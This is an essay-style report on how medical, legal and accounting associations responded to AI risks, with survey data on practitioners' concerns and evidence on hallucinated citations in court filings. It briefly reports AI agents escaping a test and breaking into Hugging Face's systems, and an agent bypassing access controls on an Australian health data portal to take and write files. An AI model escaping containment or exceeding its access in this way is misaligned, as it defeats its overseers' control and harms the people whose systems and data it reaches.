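Three months after the ABA's vote, five physicians and health researchers issued a much more direct warning in *Threats by artificial intelligence to human health and human existence* (Federspiel, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023). BMJ Global Health published the analysis on 9 May, three weeks before the Statement on AI Risk.

BMJ Group's *Doctors and public health experts join calls for halt to AI R&D* summarises three sets of threats. The first was manipulation and surveillance. The experts cited AI's role in elections in Kenya, the United States and France, and counted at least 75 countries besides China that were expanding AI surveillance. The second was cheap autonomous weapons that could kill "at an industrial scale". The third was the loss of tens to hundreds of millions of jobs over a decade, which they considered a health problem because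 unemployment is strongly associated with illness.

In all of these cases, people still direct the AI or choose to deploy it. Federspiel and colleagues separately warned about loss of control in the full sense, from self-improving artificial general intelligence (AGI). They used AGI to mean a theoretical machine that could learn the full range of human tasks and make itself more capable. They warned that such machines might harm or subjugate people, "whether deliberately or not", and that connecting them to the internet, vehicles, robots and weapons would extend their reach.

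BMJ Group's headline described a call to halt AI research and development until governments regulate it. *AI may pose ‘existential threat,’ physicians warn in BMJ*, from Becker's Hospital Review, reported a narrower call for a moratorium on self-improving AGI, which a doctor could support while still using AI to read scans.

The journal published the article as analysis and opinion, so it makes an argument but gives no new evidence about how likely the danger is. It wasn't guidance from an association, although it called on health professionals to help raise the alarm. The AMA's delegates met the following month and voted on a proposal about false medical advice.

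A few other health professionals wrote about the subject. *Global health in the age of AI* (Faerron Guzmán, 2024) argued that existential risk gave the global health community a reason to take part in AI's development, and recommended collaboration, stronger governance and attention to equity. But in May 2025 the British family doctor Richard Armitage still complained, on a website for family doctors, that health professionals had paid "almost no regard" to the threats from AGI (*Artificial general intelligence*, Armitage, 2025). His September journal article, *Artificial General Intelligence and Its Threat to Public Health* (Armitage, 2025), argued that AGI might improve itself and behave unpredictably, and that adversaries might use it for cyberattacks.

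### The precedent of nuclear weapons

Two of the five people who wrote the 2023 warning held senior posts in International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War (IPPNW), a federation of national medical organisations in 56 countries. Ruth Mitchell chaired its board and Carlos Umaña was its co-president. The five compared AI to the nuclear weapons of the 1980s, according to Axios' *Docs warn about AI's "existential threat to humanity"* (2023).

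In that decade, IPPNW's doctors argued that no health service could treat the casualties of a nuclear war, so doctors had a duty to help prevent one. The 2023 medical journal editorial *Reducing the risks of nuclear war* says that IPPNW launched the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons in 2007, and that medical organisations presented evidence on health and the environment during negotiations for a treaty banning the weapons. States adopted the treaty in 2017. By 2023, 92 states had signed it and 68 of them had become parties, but no country with nuclear weapons had joined.

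The editorial also called on health professional associations to tell their members about the threat to human survival. It urged the associations to press nuclear states to take their weapons off high alert and promise never to strike first.

The World Medical Association, which asked for a "physician in the loop" when AI informs decisions about patients, also took part in the treaty negotiations. Its members evidently thought a medical association could address matters outside the clinic.

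Still, the comparison with AI is weak, because doctors knew from Hiroshima and Nagasaki what nuclear weapons do to people, and nobody disputed that the weapons worked. The main dispute about AI is whether people will lose control of it, and a medical degree doesn't help to answer that. Doctors do know about some of the possible consequences, such as an engineered disease or a city whose hospitals can't use their computers.

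IPPNW has since tied AI to its original cause, abolishing nuclear weapons. In the October 2026 issue of IPPNW's *Vital Signs*, Mitchell said that AI "compounds and heightens" the danger of nuclear war. She argued that countries were already building AI into their nuclear weapons systems and that the process couldn't be reversed, so "we must eliminate nuclear weapons". In 2023 she and her co-authors had wanted to restrain the AI, but here she proposed the remedy that IPPNW has sought for decades. Bar associations similarly fitted generative AI into their existing conduct rules.

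### How professions responded to the events of 2026

Loss of control became harder to dismiss as theoretical in 2026. In July, OpenAI agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face's systems. That month, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which warned that progress might accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". They asked the US government to support international work on ways to deliberately slow AI progress. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged companies to slow down.

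CPA.com told accountants about the break-in and told firms to secure their own systems. The privacy association IAPP told its readers about Amodei's appeal. White, an IAPP staff writer, wrote in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* on 14 September that models increasingly showed "the potential to go rogue". This was a staff-written news story, so it didn't commit the association to a view.

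Two days later, the lawyers Harold Koh and Beatrice Walton addressed their own profession in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call* (2026). Writing as individuals, they argued that the warnings from AI companies required urgent international efforts to regulate AI. The ABA's cybersecurity task force had sponsored the resolution on human control. Around this time, its incoming co-chair described in Law360's *ABA Cyber Task Force Co-Chair Eyes AI Education Boost* how the task force could help lawyers protect client data and use AI tools well. Both aims are useful, but neither concerns human control of AI systems.

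The boldest response came from doctors outside the established associations. Armitage and two other founders launched Physicians for AI Safety in September and invited doctors and medical students in any country to sign a one-sentence statement. *Physicians For AI Safety* (Deaton, 2026) reproduces the statement with Armitage's letter to a potential signatory. The statement calls for the world to make preventing "severe harm from AI" a priority, and groups that harm with nuclear war and pandemics. Its wording closely follows the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, but replaces "extinction" with "severe harm", which a cautious doctor may find easier to sign. The signatories include Ira Helfand, a longtime campaigner against nuclear weapons.

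Armitage's letter also gave doctors a reason to think the problem already affected them. On 24 September, Australia's prime minister had disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got past the access controls on a government health data portal. The agent took non-public files and wrote files to the server, and OpenAI noticed only weeks later. Armitage concluded that health systems were now within reach of AI that its developers can't reliably control. The incident supports that claim, but it was far from a permanent loss of control over AI. The letter mentioned loss of human control and biological weapons as wider risks.

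Deaton, a blogger in Iowa, wrote that six prominent physician organisations had joined in the statement. He probably confused it with a different joint statement, about AI's role in health care, which the AMA and five other large medical associations issued on 1 October. The American College of Physicians, one of the six, published it on its website as *Statement from leading physician organizations on the role of augmented intelligence* (2026). Two days before it was issued, the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., had praised AI's second opinions as "much better informed" than any American doctor.

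Unions in other occupations signed more general declarations. In March 2026 the American Federation of Teachers and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA were among the organisations that endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which calls for keeping humans in charge of AI. Campaign groups such as Pause AI endorsed it too. An actor who worries mainly about a studio replacing her with software can support the same phrase as Pause AI, which worries about human survival. Because "control" is ambiguous, it helps to build a coalition, but an endorsement is weak evidence of what any one member of that coalition fears.

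### Should associations address catastrophic risk?

Associations have good reasons to keep quiet about loss of control, starting with their remit. An ethics committee interprets conduct rules, and no conduct rule covers what a lawyer should do about superintelligence, so leaving the subject out of an ethics opinion is justified. But large associations do much more than issue opinions. When the ABA's task force submitted Resolution 604, it had to choose which of the association's four goals the text served, and it chose advancing the rule of law over serving members or improving the profession. Adopting a policy also has little direct cost. The task force estimated no cost for its resolution, and the AMA's trustees estimated less than $500 for their policy.

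A more serious concern is that accountants and doctors lack the expertise to judge how likely loss of control is, which AI researchers themselves disagree about. An association that adopts a forecast may lose credibility if the forecast is wrong. Armitage's group dealt with this by writing a sentence that doctors can sign without endorsing any forecast or policy. A health minister could learn from the sentence that doctors are worried, but it doesn't identify a cause, a responsible party or a remedy, which make up most of what Entman expected of a full frame.

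Liability gives associations another reason to leave loss of control out of guidance for members. If a bar association told lawyers to make sure that a vendor's model would never resist shutdown, no lawyer could find that out. After an ordinary data breach, a client might cite the instruction as proof that the lawyer had ignored a known danger. Needham made the same objection to rules that require lawyers to investigate trade secrets. The objection doesn't apply to a resolution addressed to Congress or to AI companies, because such a resolution creates no duty for members.

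Associations could also argue that talk of extinction might distract members from invented citations, a claim that experiments could test. They could argue that others are better placed to do this work, but the people who build the systems say they need help. *Pacing the Frontier*, a signed statement, says the world lacks the "technical and governance tools" to slow AI development deliberately. Governance tools include contracts, inspections, reporting duties and penalties. Lawyers draft these, and auditors have long experience of checking whether a company's records match what it did.

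New laws will soon make some of this ordinary professional work. Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, requires annual independent audits of the largest AI developers from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). If a developer's safety policy promised that staff could stop any model under test within five minutes, an auditor would have to decide what counts as stopping it, examine records of past drills and perhaps watch a new one. The audit's result would matter because the July break-in lasted about two and a half days.

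Engineering firms may be better qualified than accountants to run such a test, and it isn't yet clear who will be hired to do it. But accounting bodies have said they want to examine AI systems. Since the client would help choose what they examine, a developer could leave shutdown out. The AICPA could prevent this by requiring every examination of an advanced model to cover shutdown. It would then have to explain loss of control to its members, because some of them would be signing reports about it.

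## What do practitioners say they worry about?

Lawyers and accountants mostly worry that AI will give them wrong answers. Doctors worry most about patients' privacy and about trainees who may never learn to work without AI. Hardly anyone has asked these professions about loss of control, so we know very little about their views on it.

Most of the evidence comes from multiple-choice surveys. The answer options usually come from professional associations, which also issue guidance, or from companies that sell AI to the profession.

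### Doctors

The American Medical Association (AMA) surveyed American doctors in August 2023, November 2024 and early 2026. Each time it showed them a list of uses for AI, such as drafting visit notes, and asked which ones they "currently incorporate" into their practice. The AMA's press release *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows* (2026) puts the share using AI at 81 per cent, up from 38 per cent in 2023. Bruce also reported 81 per cent, but TechTarget's *Data privacy, AI safety assurances key to physician adoption of AI* (2026) puts it at 72 per cent.

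In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), 72 per cent of doctors picked at least one AI use from the list. Another 9 per cent weren't sure which uses their practice offered, and the AMA added them to reach 81 per cent. The 2023 survey had no "unsure" option, so the fair comparison is between 38 per cent in 2023 and 72 per cent in 2026. The AMA's figure of 66 per cent for 2024, reported in *AMA Augmented Intelligence Research* (2025), also includes doctors who were unsure.

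TechTarget also gave the sample as 2,051 doctors. The AMA's own report puts it at 1,692, of whom 1,342 answered the question about use.

| | August 2023 | November 2024 | January–February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors surveyed | 1,081 | 1,183 | 1,692 |
| Picked at least one use of AI | 38% | 48% | 72% |
| Unsure which uses their practice offered | Not an option | 18% | 9% |
| More excited than concerned | 30% | 35% | 37% |
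| Equally excited and concerned | 41% | 40% | 40% |
| More concerned than excited | 29% | 25% | About 23% |

Small differences between the years mean little, because in 2026 the AMA lengthened its list of AI uses from 15 to 17 and counted partly completed surveys for the first time. The rise in use is probably too large for these changes in method to explain. Doctors' feelings changed much less, and the share who were equally excited and concerned stayed nearly the same.

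The AMA also asked whether AI would help or harm various parts of medicine. Privacy was the only one for which more doctors expected harm (41 per cent) than help (13 per cent). They were almost evenly split on the relationship between doctor and patient, with 34 per cent expecting harm and 38 per cent help. When a doctor's own institution provided the tool, 42 per cent were concerned about privacy, compared with 71 per cent when it didn't.

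In 2026 the AMA asked doctors about loss of skill for the first time. The headline figure of 88 per cent who were concerned includes those who were only mildly concerned. Seventy per cent were somewhat or very concerned about students and residents, about 40 per cent about their colleagues, and 28 per cent about themselves. Doctors who trained without AI may well have less to lose than students do, but most people also find it easier to imagine a colleague getting worse at the job than to imagine getting worse themselves. Doctors with less than ten years in practice worried more about their own skills than those with more than thirty (35 against 21 per cent).

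The medical guidance described earlier did not address this worry.

### Lawyers

Surveys differ widely on how many lawyers use AI. The State Bar of Texas' *Texas Attorneys' AI Use More Than Doubled Since 2024* (2026) gives 62 per cent, up from 30 per cent two years earlier. The ABA also found 30 per cent in 2024, according to the ABA Journal's *AI adoption is growing, but some are hesitant*; 2Civility described the respondents as 512 lawyers in private practice. The legal software company 8am found nearly 70 per cent in autumn 2025, according to LawNext's *AI Adoption Among Legal Professionals Has More Than Doubled in a Year* (2026). Bloomberg Law found 83 per cent among more than 700 lawyers, according to Bloomberg Tax's *83% of Lawyers Use AI But Efficiency Gains Lag* (2026).

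The highest figure for AI use, 94 per cent, comes from LexisNexis' *Scaling up*, a mid-2026 survey of 543 legal professionals in the UK. The Law Society, the professional body for solicitors in England and Wales, puts it at two-thirds in *The legal sector needs clarity more than flexibility*. Timing may explain some of the gap, and lawyers who answer a software company's questions about AI probably use it more than those who don't.

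The surveys agree more closely on what worries lawyers. About three-quarters of the lawyers in the ABA's 2024 survey were concerned about accuracy. LexisNexis found that 83 per cent of its UK respondents worried about false or invented output, 53 per cent about leaks of confidential data and 52 per cent about relying on AI too much.

Worry about false output has grown in Britain, from 57 per cent at the start of 2024, even though newer models hallucinate less. One reason may be that lawyers now use AI for work where mistakes matter more, since 69 per cent of those LexisNexis surveyed used it for legal research. Another may be the publicity around fake citations. Among American law firm lawyers who use AI up to twice a week, the share who felt positive about it fell from 38 per cent in 2025 to 16 per cent in 2026, according to Law360 Canada's *What Attorneys Really Think About AI* (2026).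 Doctors became slightly more enthusiastic over a similar period, so using AI more doesn't always reduce enthusiasm for it.

In the Texas survey, 59 per cent of lawyers who had chosen not to use AI cited "ethical concerns", more than any other reason. We can learn little from such a short answer, because some of them may fear breaking the rule on confidentiality and others may think it wrong to use AI at all. The Law Society reports a more specific worry, that solicitors don't know exactly what the existing rules require, for example whether they must remove clients' names before entering data into an AI tool.

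Lawyers also worry about competition. For its *2026 AI in Professional Services Report* (2026), Thomson Reuters asked legal professionals to rate several possible threats from AI. Half called the unauthorised practice of law a "major threat", up from 36 per cent a year earlier. The share who said the same about job loss rose from 15 to 24 per cent, as NY Daily Record reported. The two worries overlap, because a chatbot that gives the public legal advice may both mislead people and take work from lawyers. The bar associations' guidance did not mention job loss.

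The evidence on whether AI is eroding lawyers' skills is mixed. Bloomberg Law concluded from its survey that it isn't. Another 2026 survey, by Thomson Reuters, also covered accountants and found signs that young professionals may take longer to develop independent judgement, according to Legal Tech Monitor's *Thomson Reuters Future of Professionals Report Warns of Widening Gap* (2026). Neither survey tested anyone's skills, and people may not notice that they are losing a skill.

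### Accountants and finance professionals

The AICPA and its British partner CIMA, which represents management accountants, asked business executives about generative AI in early 2024. FutureCFO's *Organisations move ahead with test runs on GenAI, study says* (2024) reports that 71 per cent were at least moderately concerned about "potential privacy, ethical or accuracy risks", including 42 per cent who were significantly concerned. Half said their organisations had not begun to consider using generative AI.

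The question combined three risks, including data leaks and wrong figures, so we can't tell which one worried people. The survey also covers only accountants in leadership positions, such as chief financial officers. Its August 2026 round had 206 usable responses (AICPA and CIMA, 2026). Junior accountants, whose routine work AI can most easily take over, might have given different answers.

In October and November 2025, Thomson Reuters surveyed 1,514 people in law, tax and accounting, corporate risk and government. Those who thought generative AI had no place in their work gave accuracy as their main reason. According to Legal Support Network, accuracy also came first in the company's 2023 survey, where 25 per cent named it, 15 per cent named data security and 15 per cent named ethics.

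Even so, more than half of those Thomson Reuters surveyed in late 2025 chose "excited" or "hopeful" to describe their feelings about generative AI's future, and fewer than one in five chose "concerned" or "fearful". But they could pick only one feeling, whereas the AMA let doctors say they were equally excited and concerned, and 40 per cent did. Thomson Reuters also drew its sample from its own lists and left out anyone who wasn't familiar with AI, which probably excluded some of the people who distrust it most.

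Accountants and lawyers differ more clearly on how much AI should be allowed to do. Warren (2024), in *A ‘step too far’?*, reported that 65 per cent of tax and trade professionals thought it ethical to let AI give advice or strategic recommendations, but only 17 per cent of legal professionals thought the same of legal advice. The wording may explain part of the gap, since a "recommendation" leaves the decision to somebody else. Most people in every group rejected letting AI make final decisions, although 21 per cent of risk and fraud professionals would accept it. The question about final decisions was the closest any of these surveys came to covering passive loss of control.

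The surveys cover fund managers, brokers and financial planners least well. Thomson Reuters surveyed corporate risk staff, and the AICPA and CIMA surveyed chief financial officers, but neither group usually manages clients' savings. We can't infer from their answers whether investment professionals share CFA Institute's worry about many firms relying on the same models.

### How the list of answers shapes the result

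Doctors' top choice in the AMA's surveys changed when the AMA added new options. In 2024 it asked doctors to rank five government actions by how much each would increase their trust in AI. More oversight of AI medical devices led by a wide margin, with 47 per cent putting it first. In 2026 the AMA added two options, clear rules on liability and monitoring of products after they go on sale. Doctors ranked liability first, monitoring second and oversight of devices third.

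Doctors were probably concerned about liability before they could choose it in the ranking. In 2024, 82 per cent told the AMA, in answer to a different question, that not being held liable for an AI model's errors was important to them. Similarly, doctors who fear that people will lose control of AI have had no option to select, so their answers look the same as those of doctors who have never thought about it.

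In LexisNexis' *2025–26 Australian Legal AI Survey Report* (2026), 39 per cent of lawyers named false output as their biggest concern. The British figure was 83 per cent, but those lawyers could name several concerns, so the two results don't show that Australians worry less.

A survey's list of questions can also make AI look more dangerous. For *Portraying Ethical Risks of Medical AI*, researchers gave 600 doctors a list of statements about possible harms, and 52 per cent agreed that errors in AI treatment endanger lives. When the AMA asked in 2024 whether AI would help or harm clinical outcomes, 62 per cent expected it to help. A doctor could sensibly give both answers, because AI could improve outcomes overall even if its errors kill some patients.

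Open questions avoid some of these problems. When Thomson Reuters let people answer in their own words, a few compared AI to *The Terminator* or *The Matrix*. One American law firm partner expected AI to make their research job redundant, and added that a self-aware program "might send out terminators to eliminate the competition". The partner was presumably joking, but none of the survey's multiple-choice questions would have recorded the remark.

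Even the word "existential" has to be read in context. Thomson Reuters used "existential threat" for what AI might do to law firms that bill by the hour. *General Practitioners’ Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Systems* reports that nine of 18 family doctors expressed "existential anxiety", its term for the fear that AI would take over doctors' tasks.

### Who runs the surveys?

The AMA, the ABA, the State Bar of Texas and the AICPA all survey the people they advise. An association can reach its profession easily and repeat its questions for years, but it tends to ask about subjects it already works on, and can then cite the answers in support of its policies. In one industry survey, lawyers' main worries were data security (46 per cent), ethical issues (42 per cent) and distrust of the results (39 per cent). The D.C. Bar told lawyers that these worries "map directly" to the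 duties in the ABA's Formal Opinion 512. The match is less significant than it sounds, because almost any ethics opinion would cover "ethical issues".

That survey came from 8am, and bar associations often depend on such companies for data. The North Carolina Bar Association's *By The Numbers* (2026) summarises surveys by 8am, Thomson Reuters and Clio. Clio, which sells software for running a law firm, found that many small firms lacked the time to adopt new technology and suggested that they move their work onto a single platform like its own. LexisNexis, which sells AI that draws on legal sources, reported that 81 per cent of UK lawyers felt more comfortable with that kind of AI. Its figure for worry about false output may be accurate, but LexisNexis benefits when lawyers distrust ordinary chatbots.

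### Has anyone asked about catastrophic risk?

None of these surveys of doctors, lawyers or accountants included a question about whether people might lose control of AI. The closest question was in The National Law Review's *85 Predictions for AI and the Law in 2026* (2026), which asked 84 people in and around the legal profession whether AGI would arrive in 2026. About 77 per cent said no and 10 per cent said yes. The respondents came from the editor's own network and knew more about AI than most lawyers, so the publication warned against treating the results as representative. The question also covered only 2026, so a lawyer who answered "no" could still be very worried about AGI arriving a few years later.

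Gartner's *CIOs and AI fears*, an undated poll of chief information officers, shows that an occupational survey can easily cover loss of control and existential risk. Half of the respondents were only slightly worried about losing control of AI systems. Few saw AI as an existential threat, though most supported global efforts to reduce its risks. Chief information officers run companies' computer systems, so their views may not match those of doctors or lawyers.

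The answer would depend a great deal on how the question is worded. Researchers at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open question about what worried them most. Karanam concludes in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that existential risk was not a leading concern. Yet when the research group AI Impacts asked AI researchers to estimate the chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad, half put it at 5 per cent or more. The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich, who declined to take part, objects in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that such questions assume the viewpoint of people who already fear extinction.

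The two results are compatible, because someone can think there is a 5 per cent chance of disaster and still worry more about misinformation, which is already here. An association that wanted to know its members' views should therefore ask an open question before a specific one, so that the specific question doesn't influence answers to the open one.

In 2023 YouGov changed the question it asked the public about AI ending humanity, to avoid steering people towards fear. The new version listed AI beside eight other possible causes of extinction and let people answer that such an outcome was impossible. A fair comparison between the public and the professions in 2026 would require asking both the same question.

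For now, professionals and the public can be compared only on more ordinary risks, where professionals seem more worried about the public's use of AI than the public is. In the Legal Services Board's *AI tools show real promise to increase access to legal services*, 70 per cent of adults in England and Wales expected AI to make legal services easier to use, though they also wanted safeguards. But 77 per cent of the UK lawyers in the LexisNexis survey said AI was causing clients or the public to misinterpret the law. American doctors were less worried about patients asking AI general questions, but nearly half would never or rarely want patients to use it to interpret a scan or a pathology result.

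Experiments on the public also offer some evidence against the argument that talk of extinction would distract professionals from everyday errors. In 2025 the University of Zurich described three online experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Some read headlines about AI catastrophe, and others read about present harms such as discrimination. Even those who read about catastrophe worried more about present harms. Lawyers and doctors might react differently, but the result gives associations less reason to fear that one question about loss of control would make their members careless about citations or patient records.

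## Did the guidance change what practitioners think and do?

There is little direct evidence that the guidance changed what practitioners think or do. Most lawyers worry about invented citations, which bar associations warned them about, but judges, employers, insurers and newspapers were giving the same warning at the same time.

Guidance directly influences a member only if the member sees it, remembers it, changes a belief because of it, and then acts differently. If 60 per cent of members see a good ethics opinion and half of the remaining members drop out at each later step, only 7.5 per cent act differently.

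Guidance can also affect practitioners indirectly. A managing partner may read an opinion and write a policy for the firm, which junior lawyers follow without having heard of the opinion. Evidence about workplace policies therefore matters as much as evidence about what members have read.

### Do members know about the guidance?

Some bodies can reach practitioners more easily than others. In spring 2026 the State Bar of California, which licenses lawyers, emailed them an advisory on generative AI. The AICPA (2026) published an AI policy template for small accounting firms that April, but only members can download it.

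Some evidence on awareness comes from Washington State, where a state bar task force surveyed members in September and October 2024. According to LawNext's *Washington state lawyers show limited AI adoption despite growing interest* (2025), 25 per cent regularly used generative AI in their practice. Of those, 63 per cent relied on free public versions, which advice on confidentiality warns about most. Craig Shank, who worked with the task force, told Washington State Bar News' *Task Force Surveys Legal Professionals on AI and Other Emerging Technology* (2025) that members didn't know about the bar's own guides, such as one on cybersecurity, and that "awareness is not what it ought to be." He was talking about technology guides in general, so his remark is only weak evidence about awareness of AI guidance.

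The survey had 516 replies, a response rate of 5 per cent. People who answer a survey on technology are probably more interested in technology than those who don't, so awareness among all members may be even lower. The Florida Bar emailed its 2024 membership survey to 3,140 randomly chosen members, and 23 per cent replied. The bar could use a similar survey to find out, at little cost, how many members have read its AI opinion.

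Workplace AI policies are rarer than the guidance recommends. In July 2024, the ABA told law firm managers to set clear AI policies and train their staff. More than a year later, the software company 8am surveyed over 1,300 legal professionals. An article on the D.C. Bar's website reports that 9 per cent said their firm enforced a written AI policy, and that 54 per cent of firms had no structured AI training. Law360's *The 2026 AI Survey* (2026) found that most respondents had received AI training. Both training results could be right, since lawyers can take courses outside their firms and a single large firm may train hundreds of people.

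### Did lawyers already agree?

The majority of lawyers already believed some of what the guidance said before most of it came out. Bloomberg Law's *Lawyers Recognize Ethical Duty to Understand Gen AI* (2023) surveyed 452 lawyers in summer 2023. Almost 70 per cent said generative AI could be used ethically, and most thought they had a duty to understand it. California issued its guidance that November, and the ABA issued its own a year after the survey.

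Later surveys have the same problem. In the Law Society of Western Australia's *2025 Generative AI Survey Analysis*, 72 per cent of respondents named the disclosure of confidential or privileged information as a main barrier to adopting generative AI. Bar associations stressed the same risk, but lawyers learn about confidentiality long before they read anything about AI, so their concern may not have come from the guidance.

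A better test would ask lawyers something they are unlikely to guess. For example, the ABA's committee said a standard sentence in an engagement letter isn't enough consent to use a self-learning tool. A lawyer who knows this has probably read the opinion or heard about it from someone who has.

### Counting fake citations in court

Evidence about conduct comes mainly from a database that Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and researcher, started in April 2025. As Charlotin, in *AI Hallucination Cases*, explains, it covers decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material, plus a few in which AI use was alleged but never confirmed. The earliest entries are from spring 2023, and *Mata v. Avianca* is among them. The total has grown fast:

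| Date | Cases in the database |
|---|---|
| July 2025 | 160 |
| December 2025 | 712 |
| 17 May 2026 | 1,455 |
| 23 November 2026 | 2,334 |

The December figure, five or six new cases a day, comes from Ochsner's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*. The November figure comes from Robert's *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026).

These totals don't show that lawyers became more careless. Some of the early growth came from Charlotin adding old cases. The share of law firm lawyers who used AI at least three times a week also rose from 27 to 47 per cent in a year, according to Law360 Pulse's 2026 AI Survey. Fake citations became easier to find, too. Charlotin built a program that opponents and judges can use to check the references in a filing.

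The number of new cases began to fall during 2026, though probably by less than the current counts show. Robert gives 462 for the first quarter, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth so far. Charlotin added 879 cases between 17 May and 23 November, but only about 700 of the decisions in these quarterly figures can date from that period. The other cases he added must be older decisions that he found late, so the counts for the latest quarters will probably rise too.

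Charlotin credits the decline mostly to better AI models, not better-informed lawyers. An experiment by Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, gives some reason to doubt this. They gave about 100 legal drafting tasks to eight generations of free ChatGPT models and checked more than 8,000 citations. The models improved at first, but GPT-5.1 then did worse, with 6.57 per cent of its citations false. At that rate, a brief with ten citations has about an even chance of containing a false one. But GPT-5.1 came out in 2025, so newer models may still have caused the decline in 2026.

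The errors may also have become harder to spot. *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) cites a federal appeals court, which observed in February that the errors are now often false quotes or misstatements of law. Some cases may therefore be missing because nobody noticed the errors.

Many entries in the database have nothing to do with bar guidance because the filers weren't lawyers. Pfefferkorn (2025), in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, found 114 American cases involving lawyers up to October 2025 and 160 involving people who represented themselves. Bar associations don't advise the second group, so it provides a rough comparison. If the guidance had a large effect, lawyers' cases should have grown much more slowly than the other group's. Liu and colleagues' chart shows both growing steadily, though the two groups may have taken up AI at different speeds.

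Invented references also spread outside law. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Yin (2026) checked 111 million references in scientific papers and conservatively estimated that 146,932 of those from 2025 were hallucinated. The technology evidently drove much of the rise, regardless of what each profession told its members.

### Where the warnings failed

The guidance didn't get through to some lawyers. Pfefferkorn found that in many of the 114 cases, the lawyer hadn't understood that AI tools can be wrong. Ninety per cent of the firms were solo practices or had up to 25 lawyers, and firms that small are less likely to have someone whose job is to read ethics opinions and write policies. But they also make up much of the American legal profession, so this figure alone doesn't show that their lawyers are more careless.

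Other lawyers knew the danger of citing made-up cases but still did it. More guidance would hardly have helped one Alabama lawyer described in Scientific American. After learning that he had cited a made-up precedent, he promised not to do it again. According to a judge on the state's supreme court, he then cited "nonexistent cases at the end of the very next sentence".

In June 2025, England's High Court considered the limits of guidance in *Ayinde -v- London Borough of Haringey, and Al-Haroun -v- Qatar National Bank*. The judgment dealt with two cases in which lawyers had used AI, or were suspected of using it, and nobody had checked the result. In the first, lawyers for a man challenging a London council over his homelessness application cited five fake cases. The Bar Council had published its guidance on AI 17 months before the judgment.

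Local Government Lawyer's *Senior judges fire warning over misuse of AI before courts* reports that the High Court concluded guidance alone was insufficient. The judges told heads of barristers' chambers, managing partners and regulators to take "practical and effective measures" so that every lawyer understands and follows the rules. In future hearings of this kind, the court would ask whether those leaders had done so. On Entman's question of who must act, most guidance put the duty on the lawyer using the tool, while the court also put it on the people in charge.

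The judges' conclusion was reasonable, but courts see only the failures. Two bad cases show that guidance didn't reach or persuade everyone, but they don't show how many barristers read it and checked their citations. The court's warning didn't stop the problem either, as cases continued after the judgment. By late October 2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) listed 100 suspected and confirmed cases in the UK.

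The best-known failure among the accounting firms was Deloitte Australia's review of a computer system that automates penalties for people on welfare, which the Australian government published in July 2025. Chris Rudge, a researcher of health and welfare law at Sydney University, raised the alarm about the review's references. Newsday (2025) reported that the review attributed a quote to a court judgment that didn't contain it and cited academic papers that didn't exist. The review also misspelled a judge's name, according to ACS's *Deloitte to refund government over AI errors*. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations wrote to Deloitte about the allegations and demanded a response the same day.

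Deloitte acknowledged using generative AI. It refunded just over A$97,000, or 22 per cent, of a contract worth about A$440,000, CFO Dive reported. The department said the substance of the review still stood. The department called the work an "independent assurance review", which is close to what accounting bodies hope to sell to AI companies.

An accounting professor told CFO Dive that firms must review AI output as if an intern had written it. Ference had given accountants nearly the same advice in 2023. Following it would probably have caught the errors, but we don't know whether the people who wrote the review were accountants or had ever seen the advice. The case didn't end such mistakes at large firms. In June 2026, Hale reported in *A major KPMG report on AI* that another big accounting firm had published a report full of hallucinations.

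### What else could explain the changes?

News coverage probably did more than ethics opinions to make lawyers aware of fake citations, because a story about a humiliated lawyer is easier to remember than a list of duties. According to Robert, Charlotin gave four or five interviews a week in the first six months of his database.

Courts can punish lawyers as well as warn them, and Digital Journal's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes growing pressure from judges. A lawyer who checks citations after reading about a colleague's fine is doing what the bar association recommended, but for a different reason.

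Personal experience may shape attitudes more than guidance does. In 2025, 73 per cent of the law firm lawyers who used AI most often had a positive view of it, according to Law360. A year later, 44 per cent of frequent users at firms said they saw both pros and cons. Bar associations had been warning about AI throughout, which doesn't easily explain a change in that year. The lawyers may have seen more mistakes. The number of frequent users had also grown a lot, and the newer ones may have been less enthusiastic from the start.

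Clients can also change what lawyers do. Robert (2026), in *More lawyers tackle client AI use before beginning work*, reports that two firms now cover AI in their engagement letters. Although this fits the guidance on telling clients about AI, the firms did it because clients were putting financial records into chatbots and arriving with legal advice from them.

The effect of the guidance is hard to separate from the effects of these other causes because some of them also produced the guidance. California's highest court asked for the State Bar of California's 2026 update, and an insurer's employee wrote the AICPA magazine's first warning. If a California lawyer becomes more careful after reading the update, both the court and the bar contributed to that change.

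### Comparing early and late states

American states issued their opinions at different times, so researchers can separate the effect of the guidance from national trends. They can use difference-in-differences, a method that compares how much a group changed after an event with how much a similar group changed without it. A researcher could sort the states using a list such as Justia's *AI and Attorney Ethics Rules*.

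Suppose one group of states issued opinions in early 2024 and another issued none until 2025. A survey asks lawyers who use AI whether they check every citation it gives them. All the numbers here are invented:

| | Late 2023 | Late 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early states | 50% | 70% | +20 points |
| Late states | 44% | 58% | +14 points |

Checking rose by 20 points in the early states. It also rose by 14 points in states without an opinion, presumably because of news coverage and other national influences. If the early states would have changed by the same amount without the opinions, the opinions added 20 − 14 = 6 points.

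Chance alone could produce this result. If each of the four percentages comes from 400 lawyers, the margin of error on the 6-point result is nearly 10 points either way, so the true effect could be zero or negative. The researcher would need about 1,000 lawyers for each percentage to rule out zero.

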